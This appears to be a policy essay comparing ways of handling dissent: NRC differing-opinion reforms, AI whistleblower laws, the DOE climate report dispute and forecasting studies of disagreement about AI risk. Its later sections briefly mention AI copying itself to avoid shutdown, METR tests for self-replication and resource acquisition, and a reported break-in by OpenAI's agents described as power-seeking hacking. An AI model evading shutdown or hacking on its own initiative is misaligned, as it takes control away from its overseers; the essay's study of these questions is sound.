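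Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that staff use the two formal routes about ten times a year or less, while the agency makes thousands of decisions (*NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026). As with the US medical panels' three minority reports, the low count could mean either that informal talks work well or that people are afraid.

The NRC has at least treated fear as a possible problem. It revised the 2023 directive partly in response to staff surveys and a 2018 study of reprisal and "chilling effect", the impression that managers discourage or punish dissent. An NRC review of the whole programme gathered staff concerns and recommended ways to reduce the most common ones. The Office of the Inspector General's earlier *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* found more basic gaps, concluding that managers needed to define what they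 expected of the process and explain it clearly to staff.

The 2023 directive forbids reprisal, which it defines as harassment, intimidation, retaliation or discrimination, and offenders may face discipline. Managers must not count a differing opinion against an employee in a performance appraisal. An employee can also submit an opinion through a manager who withholds the employee's name, though the NRC does not guarantee confidentiality.

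Anyone who suffers reprisal can seek help through seven channels under the directive, including the inspector general and an independent federal office that investigates whistleblower complaints. One of the seven, the grievance procedure agreed with the staff union, may no longer be available. In August 2025 the NRC (2025) removed references to its union agreement from its general rules on directives, citing an executive order that excludes some agencies from federal labour relations programmes.

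Rules of this kind help only if staff trust them. Dissent evidently did not end Peck's career. He stayed at the NRC as a senior technical instructor during the dispute, and a later proposal before the California Public Utilities Commission named him as a candidate for the committee that reviews safety at Diablo Canyon. But he was a senior specialist with a doctorate and a well-documented case, so a new employee might not find his example very reassuring.

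### Quicker answers and the end of appeals

In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, Congress told the NRC to ensure that differing opinions affected its decisions and schedules in proportion to their importance for safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors, held a workshop on the agency's culture that included a session on improving the procedure. The NRC's *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), sent to Congress that July, contained a plan for a much shorter process. King announced still shorter targets in March 2026.

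| Stage | Earlier practice | July 2025 plan | March 2026 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 business days on average | 20 days | 11–15 business days |
| Differing professional opinion | Goal of 135 business days | 30 days | 11–21 business days |
| Appeal | Goal of 77 business days | Abolished | None reported |

Some of the time savings should not make reviews any less thorough. Staff who handle a case now work on it full time instead of alongside other duties, and they first check whether the NRC has already dealt with the same issue. The agency also tested the new process on two non-concurrences and finished them in an average of 7.5 business days. Neither trial involved a differing professional opinion, so it is harder to say whether the targets suit those cases. The old procedure gave the panel alone 75 business days, so a review that lasts at most 21 will have to be much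 lighter or have many more people working on it.

The larger change is that the NRC now rates each issue's importance for safety at the start. Under the 2025 plan, staff document issues of low significance and close them with no further action. Issues of medium significance are reviewed for gaps in the rules or possible breaches, and those of high significance move to other procedures. Closing trivial complaints this way is reasonable, but people often file a differing opinion because they disagree about how serious an issue is. In those cases, whoever assigns the rating settles much of the dispute before the review begins.

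Peck's case would have been hard to rate. He reported no immediate danger, which suggests a low rating, but he alleged a breach of the plant's licence, which suggests a medium one. He also argued that PG&E had not done the analysis needed to judge how serious the problem was. An employee in his position should at least be able to challenge the rating, and a second person should review every low rating.

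The NRC justifies ending appeals by pointing out that only one in 25 made a difference. That is a fair argument about value for money, but the appeals can't have cost much, since employees filed fewer than two a year. The possibility of an appeal may also have made the first decision-maker more careful, an effect the figures cannot measure. Above all, the appeal was the only stage at which somebody outside the responsible office made the decision. A smaller reform would have kept appeals for cases in which the office head rejects the panel's advice.

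King says the changes will not affect the thoroughness of reviews, and describes open debate as part of a good safety culture. He also says many of the issues staff raise "are not all that safety significant". He may be right, but an employee deciding whether to speak up could take this as a hint to stay quiet. The NRC's definition of a chilling effect includes a policy change that leads people to reasonably think the agency discourages dissent. The agency should therefore ask its staff how free they feel to object after a year under the new rules.

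### Whistleblower law and AI

Protecting someone who reports danger or lawbreaking is different from giving them a right to contest an official judgement. The NRC handles the two separately, sending allegations of fraud or misconduct to its inspector general and using its differing-opinion process for technical, legal and policy disputes. Employees who file an opinion keep their right to take a safety concern to the inspector general or Congress.

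Recent AI legislation mostly concerns the first kind of right. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

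The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, opened a channel in November 2025 for confidential reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. The act extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report such breaches. In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill called the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would give federal protection to people who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI.

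Suppose an evaluator at an AI company thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a new model would help an amateur build a biological weapon, while her manager puts the chance at one in a thousand. SB 53 may protect her if she reports a specific danger that she believes the company is ignoring. But the manager may have broken no rule and simply read the same tests differently. She then needs someone competent to compare the two estimates and explain which is better supported. A monthly update on an investigation would not give her that comparison, and an attorney general's office isn't well placed to make it.

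Government bodies that test AI also need a way to handle internal dissent. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test advanced models, and ministers or companies may rely on their results. A tester who thinks a result understates what a model can do may not be accusing anyone of wrongdoing, so whistleblower law is a poor fit. The NRC's older procedure would suit this dispute better, because it provides a panel with one reviewer chosen by the dissenter and requires a written answer.

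An AI institute's dissent process would have to be faster, since a company could release a model and replace it within 135 business days. The NRC's new target of 11 to 21 business days is closer to what an AI institute could use, if the reviewers had no other work in that time. Much of the evidence would be secret, because details of a dangerous capability can help people misuse it. The NRC has the same problem with reactor security and removes sensitive passages before it publishes a file. An AI institute could do the same and still publish, with the test result, one sentence saying that a tester disagreed and whether they thought the risk was higher or lower.

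## Adversarial review in US climate policy

In an adversarial review, officials choose the challengers, whereas NRC staff decide for themselves when to object. The result of such a review therefore depends heavily on whom the officials choose and what they hope to hear. In the 1970s the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed to keep these reviews fair by running them somewhat like trials. In 2025 the US Department of Energy (DOE) commissioned a challenge to mainstream climate science with few of those protections, and a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law.

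### The science court

Kantrowitz headed a presidential task force whose plan appeared in the journal *Science* as *The Science Court Experiment*, by Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz (1976). The court would have worked as follows:

1. It would consider only disputed statements of fact and leave value judgements to others.
2. Scientists from the opposing sides would act as advocates, presenting evidence and cross-examining one another.
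3. The judges would be impartial scientists from neighbouring fields with no part in the dispute.
4. The judges would report their findings to the officials who had convened the court. The findings would have no legal force.

In *The Separation of Facts and Values*, Kantrowitz traced the idea to the Renaissance, when science became independent enough for people to state facts that the arbiters of values found uncomfortable.

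Facts and values are harder to separate than this suggests. The sociologist Allan Mazur had circulated a similar proposal in 1974 but was less sure that it would work. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, pointed out how hard it is to show that something has no effect. He imagined an opponent of apple juice who claims that drinking five gallons a year is harmful. However many studies find no harm, a later one might find some. The judges would have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends partly on how bad a wrong answer would be, and that is a question of values.

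The one serious attempt to hold a science court came in 1977, over a 400-kilovolt power line that two utilities planned to build across 172 miles of western Minnesota. Farmers opposed the line, and Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court on its alleged effects on health and safety, but the court never met.

The farmers also had grievances that such a court could not have settled. According to Science for the People's *Farmers Topple Towers*, an article sympathetic to them, the towers were 150 to 180 feet high and stood in the middle of fields, sometimes only 300 feet from a home. The route often ran diagonally across prime farmland and avoided poorer land where corporate farms had installed irrigation. A science court can help only when a dispute depends on a question of fact, and even if judges had found the line safe, the towers would still have stood in the farmers' fields.

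### Five authors and their assignment

The 2025 dispute did seem to be about facts. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" gave the agency the legal basis to limit emissions from cars and trucks. On 12 March 2025 the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced a formal reconsideration of the finding and said the administration was driving a dagger into the heart of "the climate change religion".

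That same month the energy secretary, Chris Wright, recruited Travis Fisher, an energy analyst, to organise a report on climate science. Fisher recalls in *Why I Helped Organize the Department of Energy's Climate Report* that Wright himself listed the scientists he wanted: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Roy Spencer and the economist Ross McKitrick. These five became the Climate Working Group. In a foreword reprinted by Curry (2025), Wright says he chose them for their rigour and honesty and exerted no control over their conclusions.

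Most of what outsiders know about the group's work comes from emails that two environmental organisations obtained in court. One of the organisations, the Environmental Defense Fund (2026), quotes many of the emails in a filing against the EPA's plans. The quotations are the group's own words, though an opponent selected them. On 19 April Fisher told the authors that their "exact charge" was to update "the science relevant to the EPA's endangerment determination". He promised to do everything he could to preserve every word they wrote.

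The charge did not tell the authors what to find. But two days later, a DOE official told them that the administration planned to make both a legal argument and a scientific one based on an updated account of the science, so it already knew which side it would argue. Spencer wrote that he hoped the report would supply enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call the 2009 decision into question. He later told Waldman (2026), in *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss*, that officials had asked for science rather than policy, had put no pressure on the authors' conclusions and had kept them "in the dark" about how they would use the report. The emails make the last claim hard to accept. They are more consistent with the other two, although the Environmental Defense Fund says that Wright and his deputy commented on a draft and that the authors apparently used their comments.

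The EPA's timetable determined the authors' deadlines. They first had until 30 April and then until 28 May, when Fisher expected the EPA to include the report in its rulemaking. They filled some sections with material they had written for other projects. Several of them wanted DOE to publish well before the EPA acted, because otherwise the report might look politicised. Instead, both agencies published on 29 July. The EPA's proposal to repeal the endangerment finding cited the report at least 16 times, by Waldman's count.

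### One business day for the reviewers

DOE arranged a review by eight people, five from its national laboratories and three from its Office of Science. They received the draft of nearly 150 pages around Saturday 19 July and had until Monday to comment. The authors then had a day or two to respond. The EPA had already written its proposal using the May version and cited it by page number, so DOE asked the authors to keep everything on the same pages. Fisher told the authors in advance that he had a hunch they would reject most of the comments.

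Even so, the reviewers were blunt. One wrote that the draft covered only a small part of the research published since 2020. Another said it distorted the science much as the media coverage Wright complained about did, and listed omissions such as the decline of sea ice and the increase in heat stress. The authors replied to this reviewer only with "Comments noted."

McKitrick told Waldman that the authors had gone through all the comments carefully and revised the draft in response. Curry called the changes "fairly minor". One author found the comments tough but constructive, and another urged DOE to publish them with the authors' replies. DOE apparently never did. That was a missed opportunity, because the exchange would have shown readers where government scientists and the authors disagreed.

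Federal guidance has long set a higher standard than this for highly influential scientific assessments. Under it, agencies should choose a balanced set of named reviewers, limit the use of their own staff, and publish both the review and their response. The authors considered asking the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, but dismissed the idea as hopeless because they did not expect a fair hearing. One of them conceded that their list of possible outside reviewers looked like "pal review". The emails contain no sign that an outside review began.

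### A claim about tide gauges

One of the report's claims was that sea-level rise, averaged across US tide gauges, is not accelerating. A DOE reviewer called this misleading. This disagreement is better suited to a science court than most are, because both sides can use the same measurements.

A tide gauge measures the height of the sea relative to the land beneath it. If the sea rises by 2 millimetres a year and the land sinks by 2, the gauge records a rise of 4 millimetres a year. If the sea's rise speeds up to 4 millimetres a year, the gauge records 6. Steady sinking therefore adds to the recorded rise but cannot hide an acceleration. Curry says the report stresses the movement of land. That movement helps explain why sea level rises faster in one harbour than in another, but it explains a missing acceleration only if its rate has changed.

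The answer may also depend on which gauges the authors averaged, what period they covered and what statistical test they used, since sea level varies a good deal from year to year. Failing to detect an acceleration in a noisy record does not show that there is none, which was Mazur's point about apple juice. Judges would have asked both sides to run the same test on the same gauges. In the actual review, the reviewer commented and the authors decided how to respond, without having to satisfy anyone else.

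The National Academies reached a much broader conclusion, that the harm from human-caused greenhouse gases is "beyond scientific dispute", according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *EDF and Partners Vigorously Oppose Trump Administration Attacks on Endangerment Finding*. That could be true even if the claim about American tide gauges is correct, because the sea could rise dangerously at a steady rate and the finding also covers other harms. The gauge claim therefore does not refute the 2009 finding, nor does the Academies' conclusion prove that the gauge claim is false.

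The two sides counted errors very differently. In September 2025 Wright said that the report contained a single disputed fact (Colman, 2025, *Wright defends Trump administration's climate change report*). CBS News mentions a list of more than 100 false or misleading claims, and Common Dreams reports that 85 scientists who reviewed the document independently found it "biased, full of errors, and not fit to inform policymaking". Many of the objections concerned selection, which may help to explain the difference. For example, one DOE reviewer thought it misleading to say that climate change could boost plant growth without mentioning its drawbacks. An accurate statement can still mislead because of what it leaves out, so a court that ruled on each statement separately could miss a report's main fault.

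### Did the consensus need a challenge?

The authors and their organiser had serious reasons for their approach. Fisher argues that universities and government agencies leave little room for debate on climate policy, and that reports written by consensus lose the nuance that dissent would bring. Curry says that earlier climate assessments ignored comments from people like her, and that her group would treat public comments as an opportunity to learn. She also says the report describes uncertainties and disagreements clearly. She thinks US climate policy swings with each change of president partly because the parties share no realistic account of the risks.

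Oppenheimer and his colleagues had also complained that the international climate panel's consensus leaves things out. But they feared that it hid the worst possibilities, while Wright's group thought that official assessments exaggerated the danger. Consensus reports can err in either direction, so the general case for challenging them does not show that a particular challenger is right or justify a panel made up entirely of challengers from one side.

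In its complaint, the Environmental Defense Fund (2025) argued that Wright had chosen all five members of the panel for their scepticism, and that none of them agreed with the great majority of climate scientists. Wright wrote in his foreword that the five might not always agree. But Curry reports that each of them approved the text line by line, which is a strict form of consensus among people who began with similar doubts.

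None of this shows that the five were insincere. They had published on climate for decades and probably believed what they wrote, so "manufactured doubt" may be an unfair description of their work. The stronger criticism applies to the officials who commissioned it. Zeldin had announced his hostility to the finding before the group existed, and a rule that would use the group's results was already pending when it received its assignment. Spencer replied that governments also use the international panel's reports as tools, so it would be hypocritical to object only to his. He is right that policy use alone proves little. But a government can use an unwelcome report only if someone was free to write it, and Wright's choice of authors made such a report unlikely.

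### The law on balanced committees

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to prevent secret or biased outside influence on federal decisions, according to The Wildlife Society. Committees covered by the act must have a fair balance of members, meet in public and make their records available. The Climate Working Group met privately at least 18 times, and DOE did not disclose the group's existence until months after it had begun work.

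The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on 12 August 2025. DOE disbanded the group soon afterwards and argued that this ended the matter, but Judge William Young disagreed. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025) reports that on 17 September he also rejected DOE's argument that the group was exempt from the act because it had merely met to exchange facts or information. But he refused to issue a preliminary injunction. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he reasoned that the two organisations had already commented on the report and could challenge any later rule that relied on it.

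Young issued his final judgment on 30 January 2026. DOE had not denied failing to hold open meetings or assemble a balance of viewpoints, and he wrote that these violations were "now established as a matter of law", according to the journalist Lisa Friedman. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* shows that he considered the disclosure of records a sufficient remedy. He dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside DOE had violated the act.

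The lawsuit worked well against secrecy. Without it, nobody outside would have known about the weekend review, and in March 2026 the Environmental Defense Fund put more than 100,000 pages of records online. But releasing emails cannot add a missing point of view to a finished report. By the time of the judgment, the public had already commented on the EPA's proposal, and the five authors who had promised to answer comments on their report no longer had an official group through which to respond.

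Young also ordered DOE to disclose the names of its internal reviewers, some of whom had agreed to take part only if they remained anonymous. He thought the public interest in knowing who had influenced the report outweighed their privacy. That is reasonable for reviewers chosen to vouch for a document, but less so for government employees criticising their own secretary's project, because future reviewers may soften their criticism. An agency could avoid this problem by using named outside reviewers and giving its own staff a protected route for dissent like the NRC's.

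### The repeal goes ahead without the report

The EPA completed the repeal on 12 February 2026, less than two weeks after the judgment, and left the report out. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) found that the final rule relied on legal arguments and did not attack the science. *Trump EPA abandons climate working group report in endangerment finding repeal* (NationofChange, 2026) reported that Zeldin still had concerns about much of the science behind the 2009 finding. McKitrick told the reporters that the authors' task had been to write a report for DOE and that they had no part in the EPA's rulemaking.

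Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University and a critic of the report, thought the EPA dropped the report because it "couldn't defend it in court" (Inside Climate News, *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision*). That is plausible, but the EPA may also not have needed the report. One of its authors had written in April 2025 that the administration's lawyers seemed to believe they could win without the science. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* argues that some of the supposedly legal arguments for the repeal still depend on disputing climate science. If so, the EPA kept part of the challenge to climate science but no longer had to defend it as science.

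The rule took effect on 20 April 2026. The law firm Davis Polk notes that opponents have sued, and it expects the case to reach the Supreme Court. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program reports that 24 state attorneys general and a group of environmental and health organisations also asked the EPA in April to reconsider the rule. They argued that the final rule relied on technical analyses done after the comment period closed, so the public could not respond to them.

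### The order on "gold standard science"

In May 2025, while the five authors were writing, President Donald Trump issued an executive order on "gold standard science" that calls for considering dissenting views. In principle, the order supports both Wright's effort and the DOE reviewers who dissented from a report their own secretary had commissioned. Such a rule is useful only if it protects people who disagree with the current leadership as well as people who disagree with the scientific majority.

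The reviewers' experience shows that an agency can read an objection, write "Comments noted" and claim to have considered it. The NRC's duty to answer with reasons is more demanding.

On 23 July Fisher told the authors that political leaders insisted on calling the weekend exercise an "internal DOE review" and not "peer review", mainly because of the order and because agency rules had not yet settled what peer review meant. Koonin nevertheless described the report as "peer-reviewed" in The Wall Street Journal, which was less accurate than the officials' term.

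### Safeguards for a fair challenge

Kantrowitz's plan and Wright's panel both gave scientific dissenters a hearing, but they divided the work very differently.

| Question | Science court | Climate Working Group |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the challenge? | Advocates drawn from one side of the dispute | Five authors whom the energy secretary picked |
| Who defends the existing view? | Advocates from the other side, who can cross-examine | Nobody on the panel; eight reviewers had one business day |
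| Who has the last word on the facts? | Judges from neighbouring fields | The five authors |
| How does it treat values? | It leaves them to the decision makers | Wright's foreword ranks energy poverty above climate change as a threat |
| Does the decision wait? | The judges report to officials who have yet to decide | The EPA wrote its proposal from an unreviewed draft |

Red teams are one-sided on purpose, because a challenger who half agrees with the target may not push hard enough. But the challengers should not also judge their own case. One of Wright's authors pointed out that the writers of the international panel's reports also have the final say over their text. That is a fair reply, but those reports have review editors, whose only job is to check that the writers have dealt with reviewers' comments. A review editor would not have accepted "Comments noted" as a response.

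Finding a judge both sides accept may be the hardest part. The authors thought the National Academies could never be fair to them, and many climate scientists would presumably have said the same about anyone Wright chose. Letting each side strike names from a common list would help, much as the NRC lets an employee suggest a member of the review panel. If one side rejects everybody, the agency can still publish both cases in one document and let each side respond to the other.

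An agency should also publish the assignment and the names of those who will do it before the work begins, and should word the assignment so that either answer would complete it. It should keep any decision open until the challengers have answered their reviewers. These two conditions would have caught the main problems in 2025, when officials were already planning to argue against the finding and the May draft's page numbers restricted what the authors could change.

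The same conditions would apply if a government asked five researchers who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe to challenge the International AI Safety Report, or five who fear such a catastrophe to challenge a reassuring report. Either team could do useful work, but the government would need to let the challenged report's writers reply in the same volume, have someone from neither side judge the disputed facts, and wait for that judgment before drafting any related law.

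## Structured disputes between people who disagree about AI risk

An adversarial collaboration needs people from both sides, whereas Energy Secretary Wright chose challengers who already shared his doubts. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a US group that studies prediction, ran such a collaboration with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The participants hardly changed one another's minds, but they learned a good deal about why they disagreed.

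### Eight weeks of argument

In a larger forecasting tournament that the institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with an excellent record of predicting events, put it at 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the two sides had not spent enough time on each other's arguments, and the new project was partly a test of that suspicion.

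For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament and argued their case well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them, and the organisers expected them all to put the risk above 10 per cent. Since the organisers picked people for their disagreement, the results cannot show how common either view is.

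Participants read background material, debated on a private forum and had a video call with someone from the other side every two weeks. On each call they summarised each other's views and then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. Nearly all the cruxes had to be answerable by 2030. Participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas. The organisers used these to write 33 questions to be forecast in ten minutes each and four to be forecast in about an hour each.

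The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
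| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |

Not all of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to policy responses to AI that spring, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Simple misunderstanding does not explain the gap either. In a final survey, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. The concerned participants knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and that many things would have to go wrong first. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants saw alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, as unsolved and thought companies had reasons to rush. Some participants still felt misunderstood, so the eight weeks may have failed to produce a deeper kind of understanding.

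### How to score a crux

A useful crux has a real chance of going either way, and its answer would change somebody's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two in a score called value of information (VOI). If U is the catastrophe and C is a "yes" to the crux question, then

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

P(U|C) is a person's estimate of the catastrophe if the answer turns out to be yes. D measures how far a new estimate p is from the old one q:

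D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In one example, Alice puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She sees a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate of catastrophe rises to 28 per cent, and if it does not, her estimate falls to 15.7 per cent. With logarithms to base 10, this crux scores about 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score about 0.217, so the crux scores roughly 2 per cent of the maximum.

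That is about as good as the best questions in the study. The concerned group's top question, with a median of 2.43 per cent, was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates by 2030. The sceptics' top question, with a median of 1.15 per cent, was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk at 5 per cent or more. Each group would learn most from people like themselves changing their minds, and the median sceptic's estimate would not move at all if the alignment researchers halved theirs.

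A second score, value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people's views would be once they knew the answer to a question. The highest-scoring question concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The researchers illustrate the score with a typical pair, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

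| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The method combines their two probabilities of a yes by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.2 per cent. Weighting the two possible gaps by that figure gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35 per cent, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. By either calculation, the best question they found narrows the gap by only about one point.

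If METR's answer were yes, Yael and Blake would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would move closer together only if the answer were no. A minister who delayed a decision in the hope that METR's result would unite the experts would probably be disappointed.

Some popular subjects of debate scored zero for the median person on both sides, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4 per cent a year to 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before deployment. The concerned group put the chance of such a requirement at 80 per cent and the sceptics at 10 per cent, but neither group expected to learn much about the danger from the answer.

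These estimates are unstable. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said that two escalating AI disasters by 2030 would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37 per cent. When the organisers asked participants to spend about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17 per cent, lower than the group's estimate without any disaster. Perhaps some had realised that early disasters might prompt governments to act. A policy body that asks experts how they would react to future events should therefore give them time to think and ask for their reasons.

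### Disagreement beyond 2030

The two sides agreed more about the distant future than their headline estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. The concerned group put the chance of a severe outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent.

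The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed mainly about timing. The median concerned participant gave 2045 as the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median sceptic gave 2450. Sceptics expected robotics to lag behind, companies to adopt AI slowly, and a long tail of tasks to still need people.

The two groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics thought many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group thought its survival depended on many things all going right. No question about 2030 can settle which way of reasoning is better, although a run of accurate forecasts would be some evidence.

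*Why They Disagree* (2025) reaches a similar diagnosis with less effort. It describes an algorithm that maps the arguments of optimists and pessimists on Lex Fridman's podcast, and finds that they differ more about causes and predictions than about morals. Officials could use such a map to prepare for a hearing, but because the algorithm works from old interviews, they would still have to ask the speakers what would change their minds. The finding about morals also deserves some caution in the case of the forecasting project, because people asked for probabilities have little occasion to disagree about values.

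### The forecasts three years later

The participants made these forecasts in spring 2023, so they are too old to quote as current expert opinion. Most of the questions remain open until 2030. Questions about whether something will happen by then can resolve to yes early but to no only at the deadline, so counting results before 2030 would favor whoever expected more to happen.

Two of the questions may already be close to a yes. One was whether AI would be responsible for solving any of several famous mathematical problems, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) it released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Under the question's terms, a panel of experts decides the answer. The sceptics had put the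 chance of a solution at 20 per cent and the concerned group had put it at 10 per cent, but neither group expected a yes to make it much more worried. A solution could therefore do little to settle the argument about risk.

The other question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it showed "power-seeking behavior", which includes hacking on its own initiative. The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents seems to fit that description, but the wording is unclear about whether stopping a group of agents counts as disabling the system behind them. The METR question is harder to satisfy because an evaluator must find all three abilities, and a break-in alone would not show them.

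The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts. In 2025 it asked them to choose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for progress by the end of 2030, with no option to reject all three. Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described still had to pick one, so the survey could not show how many people held that view.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's 2026 results. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The two groups nearly agreed about when AGI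 would come, much as the two sides in 2023 had agreed about powerful AI by 2100, but this does not mean they agree about the danger. In another 2026 report, the institute warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

### A joint text from two rival camps

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. That July, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

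Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had attended, then drafted a joint text, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out eleven points of agreement. Both camps expect AI to remain a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They think it will probably not arrive before 2029, and none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

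Their agreement on policy is more immediately useful. They want independent audits of the most advanced systems, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose letting current AI control critical systems on its own, and they want governments to watch for companies that make rapid advances in secret. Because they support these measures despite disagreeing so strongly about the future, a minister has some reason to think the measures are worth having whoever is right.

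The text, as published in Asterisk, also records who disagrees about what:

- **The route to strong AGI.** Narayanan and Kapoor think developers cannot build it in a laboratory, because it needs feedback from the real world, which takes time. The *AI 2027* camp expects rapid acceleration once AI automates AI research. Its three contributors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.
- **The meaning of benchmarks.** Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that high test scores show AI can do the corresponding jobs. The others accept that there is a gap but think it is smaller.
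- **Safety without alignment.** Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in other ways of controlling AI. The others expect those controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

The camps had agreed that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent in the standard test set-up, up from about 0.5 per cent for the best model in March. This rapid progress doesn't help to decide between the camps, because both had allowed for it. They said they were working on measures that would distinguish the futures they expect, which is harder than finding predictions they share.

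The joint text leaves out at least one dispute that matters for policy. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side objects to giving "speculative" risks low priority and to delaying preparations until a risk is more immediate. People who agree that audits are good can still disagree about whether to spend public money on a danger that nobody has yet observed. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor devote a section to why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

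### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

The people in these projects believed what they argued. Official bodies often assign someone to object instead, and psychologists have tested whether assigned objectors are as effective as sincere ones.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissenters with people told to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters led others to think of more and better solutions. One likely reason is that people find it easier to dismiss an objection when they know the speaker is playing a part. But the experiment measured ideas rather than decisions, so it does not show that sincere dissent leads governments to choose better policies.

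Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that real disagreement within a group did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did. Members' confidence partly explained the effect, presumably because people feel less sure of themselves when a colleague really disagrees.

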